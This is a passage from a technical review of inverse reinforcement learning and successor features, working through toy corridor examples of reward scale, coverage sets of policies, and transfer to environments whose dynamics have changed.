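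*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses prior assumptions about the reward, including that it is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Assuming sparsity would identify the true red reward in the corridor, because that reward is non-zero for only one step and every shaped version is non-zero for at least two.

Inferring a reward that preserves behaviour is easier than recovering the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible in a game, so its goal is a reward that approximately preserves how the players respond to each other. Such a reward can predict the players' behaviour, but it may not be on the right scale to add to another reward.

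### Consistent demonstrators and strong preferences

Cao et al. and Skalse et al. both assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature. In practice it usually doesn't, and it cannot tell from recordings alone whether a demonstrator is consistent or has strong preferences. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 infers r/α. If two demonstrators both value a coin at 1 but have temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, it infers values of 10 and 2.

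This can change what the agent does when the rewards are added. With equal weights, red has a value of 0.9 from the start of the corridor and green has 0.81, so the agent goes the wrong way if the learner overstates the green reward by just over 11 per cent.

If the red demonstrator's temperature is 0.1, the choice flips when the green demonstrator's is below 0.09. A green demonstrator goes right from the start 82.3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 84.7 per cent at 0.09. If the recordings contain 100 visits to the start, chance typically shifts this frequency by almost 4 percentage points. So the learner could get the sum wrong even if both demonstrators were equally consistent. It can also use the other cells, which reduces the error, but the margin is still small.

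The size of the error needed to change the decision depends on the discount γ and the layout. The green coin is one step further away than the red one, so the choice flips when the learner overstates the green coin's reward by a factor of more than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of just over 1 per cent would be enough. If the green coin were eight steps further away and γ were 0.9, the learner could overstate the coin's reward 2.3 times without changing the decision. The yes-or-no rules that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer avoid this problem because they have no scale.

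Scale matters much less when the goals don't compete. Under "red, avoid green", the corridor agent goes left from the start no matter how badly the learner has scaled the two rewards. The CoinGrid mixtures that Filos and colleagues tested are mostly of this kind, since the agent should collect every coin with a positive value and avoid every coin with a negative one. Perfect scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards had matching scales.

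Inferring a reward has no advantage over cloning here, since a product of two clones favours the more consistent demonstrator in the same way.

### Features that occur together

Inference may also assign the reward to the wrong feature. Suppose that a bell rings whenever someone enters either coin's cell. The red demonstrator walks left from the start and never makes a mistake. This behaviour fits a reward of 1 for the red coin, but it also fits a reward of 1 for hearing the bell, since the nearer cell that rings it is on the left. The green demonstrator's recordings don't settle which reward is right, because they only show that the green demonstrator ignores the nearer cell. A preference for few non-zero weights doesn't settle it either, because both rewards have just one.

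The two explanations lead to different actions once we add the green reward. If the red demonstrator wanted the red coin, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.81, so the agent goes left. If the red demonstrator wanted to hear a bell, the green coin's cell gives a reward of 2, so going right is worth 1.62 and the agent goes right.

Enough recordings of a soft-optimal demonstrator will distinguish any two features that differ in a reachable part of the environment, because the demonstrator eventually tries everything. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the temperature is known, unlimited recordings determine the reward except for shaping, S′-redistribution and the rewards of unreachable transitions. Confusing two features that do not differ in any reachable part does not affect any mixture in the same environment.

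Real recordings are limited, and better demonstrators' goals are harder to tell apart. At a temperature of 0.1, a demonstrator who wanted the red coin would go left from the start 85 per cent of the time, and one who wanted a bell would do so 71 per cent of the time. About 100 visits to the start would usually be enough to tell them apart. At a temperature of 0.02, the first would go the wrong way about once in 5,000 visits and the second about once in 90, so the learner would need roughly 500 visits.

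### Observing the same preference in two settings

The learner can get rid of shaping by watching two demonstrators who have the same reward but different discounts or dynamics. Cao and colleagues' formula expresses the reward in terms of a policy and a value function. Setting the two demonstrators' expressions equal eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. If the discounts or dynamics differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

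Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a learner can check. A matrix built from the two discounts and the two sets of dynamics must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also recovered a reward up to a constant in a 100-cell grid by observing two experts, whose moves were random 20 and 40 per cent of the time respectively. This also worked when the experts differed only in their discounts.

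A deadline can serve the same purpose. As it approaches, future rewards matter less, and the resulting changes in behaviour help the learner separate immediate rewards from future ones. Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed this for demonstrators who act for a fixed number of steps under a reward that stays the same over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics.

The environment must also allow enough variety in the agent's paths to identify the reward. If an agent in a corridor has to move at every step and the walk never ends, it always alternates between odd and even cells. A bonus of 1 in every even cell and a penalty of 1/γ in every odd cell then cancel out, so the demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal them. If the agent could also stand still at the start, a deadline of four steps or more would be enough.

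Some rewards cannot be inferred, however many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. A preference for sunny days doesn't affect behaviour, because no action brings more of them. It doesn't matter when rewards are added, since every policy receives the same bonus, but it could affect which of two rewards is larger on a sunny day.

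Known features can remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Without further assumptions, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two experts were enough to recover the weights exactly. Features that a learner must discover are less useful because they may include the shaping, as the ΨΦ-learning theorem allows.

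Observing more environments still doesn't determine the scale. Every term in the equations is proportional to the temperature α, so a learner that assumes double the true temperature for both experts infers double the values and double the reward. The method removes shaping, which is harmless when rewards are added, but leaves the scale unknown, which is a problem for adding them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can choose the environments, and proves that the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Cao and colleagues note that this approach also identifies the reward only up to a scale and a constant.

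The constant is harmless when a task never ends, because every policy collects it on every step, but it can change which policy is best when a task can end. In the corridor, where reaching the red coin ends the task, an extra 0.2 per step would make pacing back and forth worth 2 and walking to the coin worth only 1.28.

### Setting the exchange rate

One partial remedy is to infer all the rewards in terms of the same features, as Filos et al. and Abdulhai et al. do. Adding two weight vectors then combines weights on the same features, but the vectors' lengths may still not be comparable. Abdulhai et al.'s features are in units of reward because they come from tasks with known rewards. However, the method still infers a demonstrator's weights using a soft-optimal model with a fixed temperature, so the weights have the right length only if the demonstrator makes mistakes as often as the model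 assumes.

A few observed rewards can supply the scale that inferred rewards lack, and one episode was enough for the ΨΦ-learning agent in CoinGrid. That agent estimated its weights from the new rewards and never added the demonstrators' weights, so its success is not evidence that the inferred rewards would have added up correctly without observed rewards.

Regression can fail if the features contain shaping. An agent that walks to the red coin receives rewards of 0 and then 1, but the shaped red reward in the table is 0 on both steps, so no weight makes them match. ΨΦ-learning should be less vulnerable because it also trains φ on the agent's own rewards. Instead of using regression, a learner with fixed features can compare whole trajectories from the same starting cell, since shaping lowers both returns equally. Going left from the start earns 0.9 more than going right under both the original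 red reward and the shaped one. If the difference is 9 under the inferred reward, the learner should divide that reward by ten.

People can also set the scale by choosing between outcomes. Suppose a user would take the red coin from the start and the green coin from cell +1. If the green coin is worth c times as much to them as the red one, the first choice implies that 0.81c is less than 0.9, and the second that 0.9c is more than 0.81. So c lies between 0.9 and 1.11, and every value in that range gives the right decision in all four cells. Two choices are enough for this mixture, but a mixture with weights close to a point where the best decision changes would need more.

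Skalse and colleagues find that perfectly consistent answers to such comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Noisy answers reveal more, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, but this depends heavily on an exact model of the mistakes and on unlimited data. Choices between gambles measure relative value more directly. If a user standing one step from both coins is indifferent between a certain green coin and a 50 per cent chance of a red one, the green coin is worth half as much as the red one. When one person compares both coins in the same question, an unknown temperature affects both sides equally and cancels out of the ratio.

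Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) studied a related problem, in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats each reward as evidence about a single underlying reward and infers that reward from all of them, rather than adding them together. This suits a designer with one goal but not two demonstrators who want different things.

If one person demonstrated both tasks, recordings of that person choosing between the coins would reveal the exchange rate. If two people demonstrated them, the recordings don't contain an exchange rate between one person's rewards and the other's, so the user has to decide how much each person's preferences should count. This takes one number for each additional demonstrator, and the same numbers work for every weighted mixture of their rewards.

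## How many learned behaviours are needed to cover all mixtures

Once the user has chosen the weights, the reward for a mixture is a weighted sum of the task rewards. The agent still needs a policy that maximises that reward, which the demonstrators may never have shown.

Suppose an agent stands where three paths meet, with a coin three steps along each. One coin is red, one is green and one is amber. The amber coin counts as 0.7 of a red coin and 0.7 of a green coin, so its features are (0.7, 0.7). The episode ends when the agent reaches a coin, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the start, the red demonstrator goes to the red coin and the green demonstrator goes to the green coin.

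Discounting multiplies the value of a coin three steps away by 0.81. On an equal mixture (0.5, 0.5), the red or green coin gives a return of 0.405 and the amber coin gives 0.567. An agent that applies generalised policy improvement (GPI) to the two demonstrators' policies gets 0.405, about 71 per cent of the best return.

GPI misses the amber coin because it tries one new action and then assumes that the agent goes back to an old policy. After one step along the amber path, the red policy would turn back and reach the red coin on the fifth step, which is worth 0.33 on the mixture. The agent compares this with 0.405 and never takes the amber path. If the amber coin were next to the start, GPI would collect it with one new action, for a return of 0.7. GPI would also succeed if the agent started one step along the amber path, because the next cell is beside the amber coin. From there even the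 red policy would collect the amber coin, since 0.7 now is more than the 0.66 it would get from a red coin five steps away.

The agent can evaluate the amber coin, but it has no policy that goes there. The same difficulty arose in the tricky tasks of Hunt and colleagues, where the best policy was unlike either of the old ones.

### Three policies for every weighting

Adding an amber policy to the library solves the problem, and no other policy is needed for any non-negative weights. The table shows the return from the start.

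| Weights (red, green) | Red policy | Green policy | Amber policy | GPI over red and green | GPI over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.567 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.486 | 0.324 | 0.567 | 0.486 | 0.567 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.567 | 0.405 | 0.567 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.162 | 0.648 | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

When the weights add up to 1, the amber policy always earns 0.567. The red policy beats it when red's weight is above 0.7, the green policy beats it when red's weight is below 0.3, and amber is best in between. Negative weights add only one more case, in which both kinds of coin carry a penalty and the best policy is to move around without touching any.

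Researchers call such a library a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weighting. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its successor features from the start. The red policy is at (0.81, 0), the green policy at (0, 0.81) and the amber policy at (0.567, 0.567). The best policy for a weighting w is the point furthest in the direction of w, so the coverage set consists of the outer corners of the region that policies can reach. If the amber coin were worth only 0.45 on each feature, the amber policy's point would fall below the line between red and green, and it would not be the best policy for any non-negative weights.

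The size of the set depends on the environment. It is three here, but Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that it often grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Finding the missing policies

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) gives a procedure for building the set. It observes that learning successor features is the same problem as *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which an agent pursues several goals and the user decides later how much each one matters. The procedure uses an existing algorithm from that field, optimistic linear support, to choose which weightings to train on.

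In the amber world, the algorithm first trains the red and green policies, one for each extreme weighting, (1, 0) and (0, 1). As red's weight rises from 0 to 1, the return of the better policy falls to 0.405 at equal weights and then rises again. This turning point is called a *corner weight*. An older theorem guarantees that the library's largest shortfall is at one of the corner weights, so the algorithm needs to train only there.

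The algorithm ranks the corners by how much they could improve. No policy can earn more than 0.81 on the red task or on the green task, so none can earn more than 0.81 on their equal mixture, and the possible gain at that corner is 0.405. The agent trains on that weighting and finds the amber policy, which creates two new corners at red weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The return at each is 0.567 and could be at most 0.664. Training at both corners finds no new policies, and the algorithm stops after five training runs with a complete set of three policies. In general, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies plus the number of corners.

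Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI over a complete set is optimal for every weighting. This follows because the set already contains the best policy for each weighting, and GPI never does worse than any policy in the set. GPI is more useful while the set is incomplete. The 2022 paper shows that GPI's loss is at most the loss of an agent that picks the best single policy in the library. With only the red and green policies, both losses are 0.162 at equal weights, so the amber world is a worst case for GPI.

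GPI does much better on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test. A submarine in a 10 × 11 grid collects one of ten treasures and loses a point for every step, and each treasure is best under some weighting. With GPI, three learned policies were enough to reach the best return for every weighting, whereas the library without GPI needed 13 training runs. Routes to the distant treasures probably pass near the closer ones, so one new action is often enough to reach a closer treasure. This is not true on three separate paths.

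The researchers also trained a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets. Their method solved every weighting after five policies, while the alternatives still fell slightly short after fifteen. In a four-room grid, however, a method that always trains on the weighting where the library scores worst did better than theirs for the first five policies, but then stopped improving.

These results all assume non-negative weights that add up to 1, which excludes tasks with a negative weight, such as "red, avoid green". Alegre and colleagues say that this restriction loses no generality because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but rescaling cannot turn a penalty into a reward. A designer can include such a task by adding the negative of the green-coin feature as a new feature, just as Deep Sea Treasure has a feature of −1 for each step. Allowing a penalty on every feature this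 way doubles the number of features, which matters if the coverage set grows exponentially with that number.

### When a few policies are enough

The set of learned behaviours can stay small if the features do not interfere with one another. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) consider k features that the agent can control independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. They divide each feature's range into m bins and train k × m policies, one to bring each feature into each bin. They prove that GPI over these policies can achieve at least (m + 1)ᵏ goals, where the added 1 is the option of ignoring a feature. With three features and five bins, 15 policies cover at least 216 goals.

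The agent is guaranteed to achieve the goal, but it may not take the best route. The guarantee's main condition also fails in the amber world, because collecting the red coin ends the episode before the agent can collect the green one.

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) presents a similar approach that uses only one policy per feature, each pursuing its own feature and avoiding the others. According to Alegre and colleagues, the approach requires independent features and deterministic dynamics, and its guarantee holds only without discounting. It performed poorly in their tests on the four-room grid with discounting, and they think the discounting was the cause.

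### Planning over all policies at once

Instead of training one policy at a time, an agent that knows the dynamics can calculate the whole region of reachable points. The method in *Successor Feature Sets* does this with a Bellman equation for sets. In a world where the agent can see its state, the set of feature totals that it can reach from state s is

Ψ(s) = the convex hull, over all actions a, of φ(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s′)].

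The expectation adds the sets of the possible next states, each weighted by that state's probability. The convex hull fills in the space between the points, because an agent can choose at random between policies. Beside the amber coin, the set includes (0.7, 0.7). One step back it includes (0.63, 0.63), and at the start it includes (0.567, 0.567) along with the red and green points. The agent therefore finds the amber policy without being given an amber weighting. For a new w, it picks the point furthest in the direction of w and takes the action that leads to it.

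This guarantees the best policy for every w, including negative ones, but the exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the planning horizon. In experiments on a simulated car climbing a hill and on 18 × 18 grids, the researchers therefore fixed a list of directions and kept only the furthest point in each. The error was smaller when they kept more points, and larger when the world had more features or the agent saw only part of its state.

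### One network for every weighting

Storing a separate network for each policy soon becomes impractical. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, use one network, ψ(s, a, z), where z is the weight vector of the task for which a policy is best. Its value on any task w is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z) · w.

Keeping z and w separate lets the agent evaluate a policy trained for one weighting on a different one. For a new task w′, it can apply GPI to any set of z vectors. If the set contains only the training tasks, this is ordinary GPI. If it contains only w′, the agent relies on the network to generalise to a weighting it was not trained on. This second case resembles how a forward-backward model is used, but with features chosen or learned in advance.

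The bound from Borsa and colleagues has one term that grows with the distance from w′ to the nearest z in the collection, and another that grows with the largest error in ψ for any z in the collection. Adding w′ to the collection reduces the distance to zero, but if the network is inaccurate at w′, the error can be large and GPI may act on an inflated estimate.

Borsa and colleagues note that guessing at untrained weightings works when values change smoothly with the weights. In the amber world, the best return changes continuously, but the best policy's successor features jump from (0.81, 0) to (0.567, 0.567) when red's weight falls below 0.7. A network trained only on the red and green tasks has no data about this jump. It could learn the amber policy by training on weightings near the middle, but because this adds training, using a single network saves storage more reliably than it saves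 training.

Combining such a network with GPI guarantees only a return at least as high as that of the best policy in the chosen collection. That return is 0.405 on the equal mixture if the collection contains just the red and green policies. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) nevertheless describes zero-shot solutions to new tasks as "guaranteed" with this combination.

A single network saves time when the agent acts. Di Ventura and colleagues use *instant extraction* for methods whose computation at that stage does not depend on the number of policies. A network that takes w′ as its only z qualifies, but GPI over a library does not because it has to evaluate every policy.

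### Changing the weights along the way

Ordinary GPI uses the same weights at every step. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) describes how an agent can choose the weights instead. The known skills are like piano keys, and weighted combinations of their features are like chords. A separate *meta-policy* chooses a chord z in each state, and GPI over the known skills turns it into an action. The agent can then pursue red for a while and green afterwards, or choose weights other than those of its actual task because they lead to better behaviour.

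Alegre and colleagues asked in 2025 which base policies an option keyboard needs. Their method starts with one base policy and trains a meta-policy on top of it. For a given task, it then looks for a state where taking some action and then following the meta-policy would earn more reward than following the meta-policy from that state. If it finds one, the keyboard cannot produce the best behaviour for that task, so the method trains a new base policy for it and repeats the process.

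With only the red and green policies, no choice of weights ranks the amber path above the other two at the start. But if the agent took one step along the amber path, GPI would then follow it to the end, for a return of 0.567. The test detects this gain of 0.162 over 0.405, so the method trains another policy.

Alegre and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the resulting agent is optimal for every non-negative weighting. It never needs more base policies than a convex coverage set contains, but it may need as many. They give separate corridors as an example of a world where the keyboard does not reduce this number, and the amber world is one of these. The keyboard helps when the best policy for one weighting can be put together from parts of others. In their highway simulation, the agent had to drive fast and stay in the rightmost lane. It used one policy to accelerate while that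 lane was occupied, another to move into the lane, and then the first again.

In Minecart, a standard test with three features, the keyboard agent came close to the best possible return with only two or three base policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block towards two, four, six or eight possible targets, with one feature for each. The keyboard agent's lead over the 2022 algorithm grew with the number of targets. Both methods had the same amount of training, but the keyboard agent spent half of it on the meta-policy.

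Counting base policies therefore understates how much the agent has to learn. The meta-policy must select the right chords for each weighting, and the method trains it at every corner weight it finds until none is left, so the complexity of the coverage set reappears in the meta-policy's training. The researchers argue that the meta-policy is easier to learn than a new policy because the agent can often keep the same chord for many steps, and their results support this in the environments they tested.

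### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Suppose a user of the amber world wants both colours together, so any coin that scores at least 0.6 on both features should give a reward of 1. No weights can express this. The red and green coins should give no reward, which forces both weights to zero, and then the amber coin gives no reward either.

One solution is to store more than totals. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a function ξ(s, a, φ) that predicts how often the agent will encounter each possible feature vector φ, with later encounters discounted. The value of a policy is then

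Q(s, a) = Σ ξ(s, a, φ) · R(φ), summed over all feature vectors φ,

where R can be any function at all. For the amber policy, ξ is 0.81 for the vector (0.7, 0.7), so its value for the new request is 0.81. The price is an entry for each feature vector, and with ten features that can each take two values there are already 1,024 of them. Taken to the limit, every possible transition gets its own feature. Alegre and colleagues note that this makes every reward a weighted sum, but it requires |S|² × |A| features, or 72 even for the six-cell corridor.

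This lets the agent evaluate policies but does not supply any. With only the red and green policies in its library, the agent predicts a return of zero for every action at the start, so GPI gives it no basis for choosing one action over another.

The option keyboard can handle some non-linear rewards without extra features. Alegre and colleagues prove that it can produce the best policy if, in every state, the best action is also best for some weighting. They also give a counterexample in which it cannot, because the best outcome has features (1, 1) but no weights rank it above all the alternatives, so no meta-policy can choose it, whatever the base policies are. Similarly, a user who wants to maximise the smaller of the two features would choose a coin worth 0.45 on both over a red or green coin, but no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks that coin first.

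Order is a common source of non-linear rewards. Collecting red and then green gives the same undiscounted feature totals as collecting green and then red. Grimm and colleagues explicitly exclude tasks where order matters, such as cooking a meal. A keyboard agent can do these tasks if its state shows what it has already collected, because it can play a red chord until the red items are gone and then a green one.

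The 2025 paper tested this in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. GPI with fixed weights could not follow this order, and an agent that learned from scratch also failed. The keyboard agent learned to follow it, but was not zero-shot because it had to train a new meta-policy on this task.

### When the library pays for itself

An agent that needs only one mixture should usually train on it directly. In the amber world, learning the equal mixture takes one training run, whereas learning the complete set takes five. If all runs take equally long, learning the set saves training time from the sixth mixture onwards. Demonstrators can reduce the training needed by supplying the red and green policies, but someone still has to practise the amber one.

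Published comparisons often leave out some of the training needed to build the library. In one experiment by Alegre and colleagues, a simulated arm received a new task every 10,000 steps, and GPI did as well as or better than the other methods, including an agent that had to keep relearning. But building the library had taken 15 training runs of 200,000 steps each, or three million steps in total, which is as much experience as 300 of the new tasks provided. According to their earlier results, five runs would have been enough, which would lower the figure to 100 tasks.

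The Deep Sea Treasure result has a similar limitation. Training three policies took 300,000 steps, compared with 1.3 million for a library that was complete without GPI. But the researchers could tell that three policies were enough because they knew the best return for every weighting. The algorithm ranks its corners by the best single policy, not by GPI, so an agent relying on it would have continued for at least ten more runs before it could be sure.

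The savings are still real when there are few features and many mixtures, partly because experience with recorded features can be reused. When the agent takes a step while practising the red task, the recorded features can be used to compute what that step would have earned under any other weighting. One set of recordings can therefore help train many policies, provided it covers the places they need to visit. The keyboard method trains its meta-policy this way.

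With many features, the coverage set may grow exponentially, as it does in the random world that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed. An agent then has to accept an incomplete library of policies, and its loss depends on which ones are missing. Features help here too, because the agent can calculate which weightings could still improve most and practise those next. Cloned policies without values do not provide this information, so an agent with only the red and green clones cannot tell that it should practise the equal mixture.

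## Whether combined behaviour survives a change in the environment

A library of policies that covers every weighting covers only one environment, but the usual argument for inferring rewards is that a reward still applies after the environment changes. Whether a mixture of rewards keeps this advantage depends on how much of the agent's knowledge describes the task rather than the old environment.

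### A wall in the corridor

Suppose someone builds a wall between cells 0 and −1 of the corridor. A step left from the start now leaves the agent where it is, and the red coin is out of reach. The user still wants red to count double, so w = (2, 1) is still correct. The table compares the agent's stored successor features for the start with the true ones after the change.

| First step, then policy | Stored ψ | True ψ | Stored value | True value |
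|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then "go left" | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.80 | 0 |
| Left, then "go right" | (0, 0.66) | (0, 0.73) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Right, then "go left" | (0.73, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.46 | 0 |
| Right, then "go right" | (0, 0.81) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An agent that applies generalised policy improvement (GPI) to its stored ψ computes a value of 1.80 for stepping left. The wall blocks it, so it stays in the same cell, repeats the calculation and keeps trying to step left forever. An agent that replans with the same w and a correct map walks to the green coin and earns 0.81.

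Measuring ψ again for the two old policies would also fix this case, as the last column shows. But if the builder also opened a side passage from cell +1 through two new cells to the red coin, the agent could reach that coin in four steps, for a return of 1.46. If both old policies turn back whenever they are in the passage, GPI would still go to the green coin even with perfectly accurate ψ, while planning from scratch would find the passage.

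An extended value function adds the penalty for travelling to a goal to the reward for stopping there, so blocking a doorway makes the first part wrong but not the second. In a forward-backward model, the task vector z still describes the reward after the change, but the forward network F predicts state visits in the old environment. A cloned policy contains no separate description of the task, so it can't be used to plan in the new environment. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent following a product of the red and green clones, with red weighted double, would turn back from the green coin about 99 per cent of the time, even when standing next to it.

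The stored predictions that let an agent solve a new mixture of tasks at once therefore also make it less robust to changes in its environment, because a new wall makes those predictions wrong. The learned reward still holds, but it helps only if the agent has time to optimise it again and either a good enough model or enough new experience to do so.

Inferred rewards also transfer less well than w = (2, 1) suggests, because a learner can usually recover them only up to potential shaping. Shaping is harmless in any environment if the agent computes it from the state it actually reaches. But a learner may assign the shaped reward to the state and action alone, so that the reward still assumes the next state from the old environment. In the shaped rewards from the earlier corridor example, a step left from the start gives 0 for red and −0.154 for green. An agent that receives this for pushing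 against the wall loses 1.54 in total if it pushes forever and 1.80 if it walks to the green coin, so it keeps pushing. If it instead computes the shaping from the state it reaches, it would lose 2.61 by pushing forever, so it correctly walks to the green coin. The features that Filos and colleagues learn depend on the state and action, so they could have this problem.

### Correcting the stored predictions

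*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) already distinguished transfer to a new reward from transfer to a new environment. If only the reward changes, the agent needs a new weight vector w. If the maze or the robot's dynamics change, the agent also has to adapt its successor features, and the method helps it do this by learning mappings between the old and new tasks' features.

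Abdolshah and colleagues treat the old ψ as a noisy measurement of the new one. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that weights measurements by their reliability and uses them to estimate values for similar states. Suppose that in the corridor the model's initial estimate for "go left" is 0 with variance 1, and the old measurement is 0.9 with a noise variance of 0.11. The estimate becomes 0.81. One measurement of 0 in the new corridor, with a noise variance of 0.01, then lowers it to 0.07. The agent therefore starts with useful estimates where the environments agree and can correct them where they differ.

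The method needs successor features from the old environments and experience in the new one, which it also uses to estimate w. Users choose how much extra noise to assign to the old measurements, based on how different the environments are. Abdolshah and colleagues also bound the loss from using a policy that is optimal in another environment. The bound keeps the familiar reward term and adds one that multiplies the difference in transition probabilities by differences in the values the policies achieve. They report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks.

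*Robust Successor Features* aims to predict the effect of the change without learning again. It describes the dynamics with weights, just as w describes the reward:

p(s′ | s, a) = φ_dyn(s, a, s′) · p.

For the corridor, the two entries of φ_dyn could be the transition probabilities without and with the wall, so p = (1, 0) means an open corridor and p = (0, 1) means a blocked one. The agent learns a matrix τ for each policy and each set of reference dynamics q, and estimates a policy's value as pᵀτw.

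This estimate uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the reference dynamics for the rest. In the blocked corridor, an agent with a τ learned in the open one would correctly predict that a step left goes nowhere. It would then assume that the way was clear from the next step onwards, and value the step left at 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. That is more than it expects from going right, so it would push against the wall forever. Adding a τ learned in a blocked corridor would not help, because GPI takes the maximum, which would still be the mistaken 1.62. The paper's bound on GPI's loss has a term for the mismatch in dynamics, which disappears only when all the reference dynamics approach the true ones.

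In a grid world with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, the method reached 93.6 per cent policy accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for a universal successor features network that did not model the dynamics. The method's architecture reached 86.8 per cent when only the rewards varied in training and 91.3 per cent when only the dynamics did, so most of the gain came from training under different dynamics. The method needs that variation in training, and it assumes that every new environment is a mixture of known components.

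### Training one model in many environments

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) explain why training a forward-backward model on data from many environments fails when the agent can't see which environment it is in. The model averages its predictions over all of them. If half of its data came from the open corridor and half from the blocked one, it would predict that a push against the wall gets through half the time. With w = (2, 1), a step left would be worth 1.64 and a walk to the green coin 0.81, so in the blocked corridor the agent would push against the wall forever.

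The proposed remedy, *Belief-FB*, uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to summarise the new environment's dynamics as a vector h. The transformer's input is a short recording of random exploration there, without rewards. The forward network F then takes h as an extra input. A second version, *Rotation-FB*, also draws the training vectors z from a region around h, so that policies for different dynamics interfere less.

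The researchers tested both on four problems. In the first, they trained the models on randomly generated four-room mazes and tested them on 20 new ones, with a goal in each of three rooms. The agent saw only its own coordinates and had to infer where the walls were. In another, a simulated four-legged "ant" trained to walk forward in wind from 16 directions, then was tested in wind from four new directions, all within a quarter of the compass left out of training. A third problem was a manipulation scene with less friction in testing than in training. The table gives the average scores, which are not comparable between problems.

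| Method | Mazes: seen | Mazes: new | Wind: seen | Wind: new | Friction: seen | Friction: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Forward-backward with environment label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

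The ordinary model did badly even in mazes it had trained on, which fits the explanation that it averages. In new winds, it scored no better than random movement. The model that received each environment's label did best in familiar conditions but almost completely failed in new ones, so telling the environments apart is not enough. Rotation-FB lost between 14 and 28 per cent of its score in the new conditions in the table, and about 38 per cent on the fourth problem, steering a point through randomly generated mazes it had not seen.

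These gains depend on varied data. Performance in the mazes rose quickly up to about 25 training layouts and then levelled off. The exploratory recording was also useful only when it was about as long as a whole episode (100 steps). Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration may miss the places that distinguish one complex environment from another.

The tasks were single goals or walking forward, so the experiments don't test mixtures. Adding task vectors should still work in Belief-FB, because all environments share the backward network B that produces them. It may work less well in Rotation-FB, which trains policies mainly for vectors near h, because the sum of two task vectors could be far from h.

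Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing new mixtures and new dynamics together. In their grid world, each cell has its own random reward, so every task is a new list of weights. They also shuffled the cells to create environments in which any two cells might be neighbours. Behavioural foundation models adapted to unseen rewards within six episodes in a fixed grid, but their performance collapsed when their training data came from several grids. Adding a running estimate of the dynamics, learned without rewards, restored their ability to adapt, and their results on new tasks improved as the training set grew.

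The same researchers then varied wind and gravity while a simulated humanoid followed recorded motions. The table shows the average error in joint positions.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with estimate of the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Variation made the model more robust, but somewhat less accurate in familiar conditions. The estimate of the dynamics recovered about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy, but reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions by only 4 per cent.

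### Choosing a policy that tolerates change

Another approach keeps the pretrained model unchanged and looks for a better z. Li and colleagues tried this with BFM-Zero by attaching a 4-kilogram weight to the humanoid's torso and asking it to stand on one leg. With the original z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a new z by trying candidates and choosing the best, with an added reward for holding the right foot off the ground. With the new z, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced tracking error by about 29 per cent for a leap on a surface with different friction.

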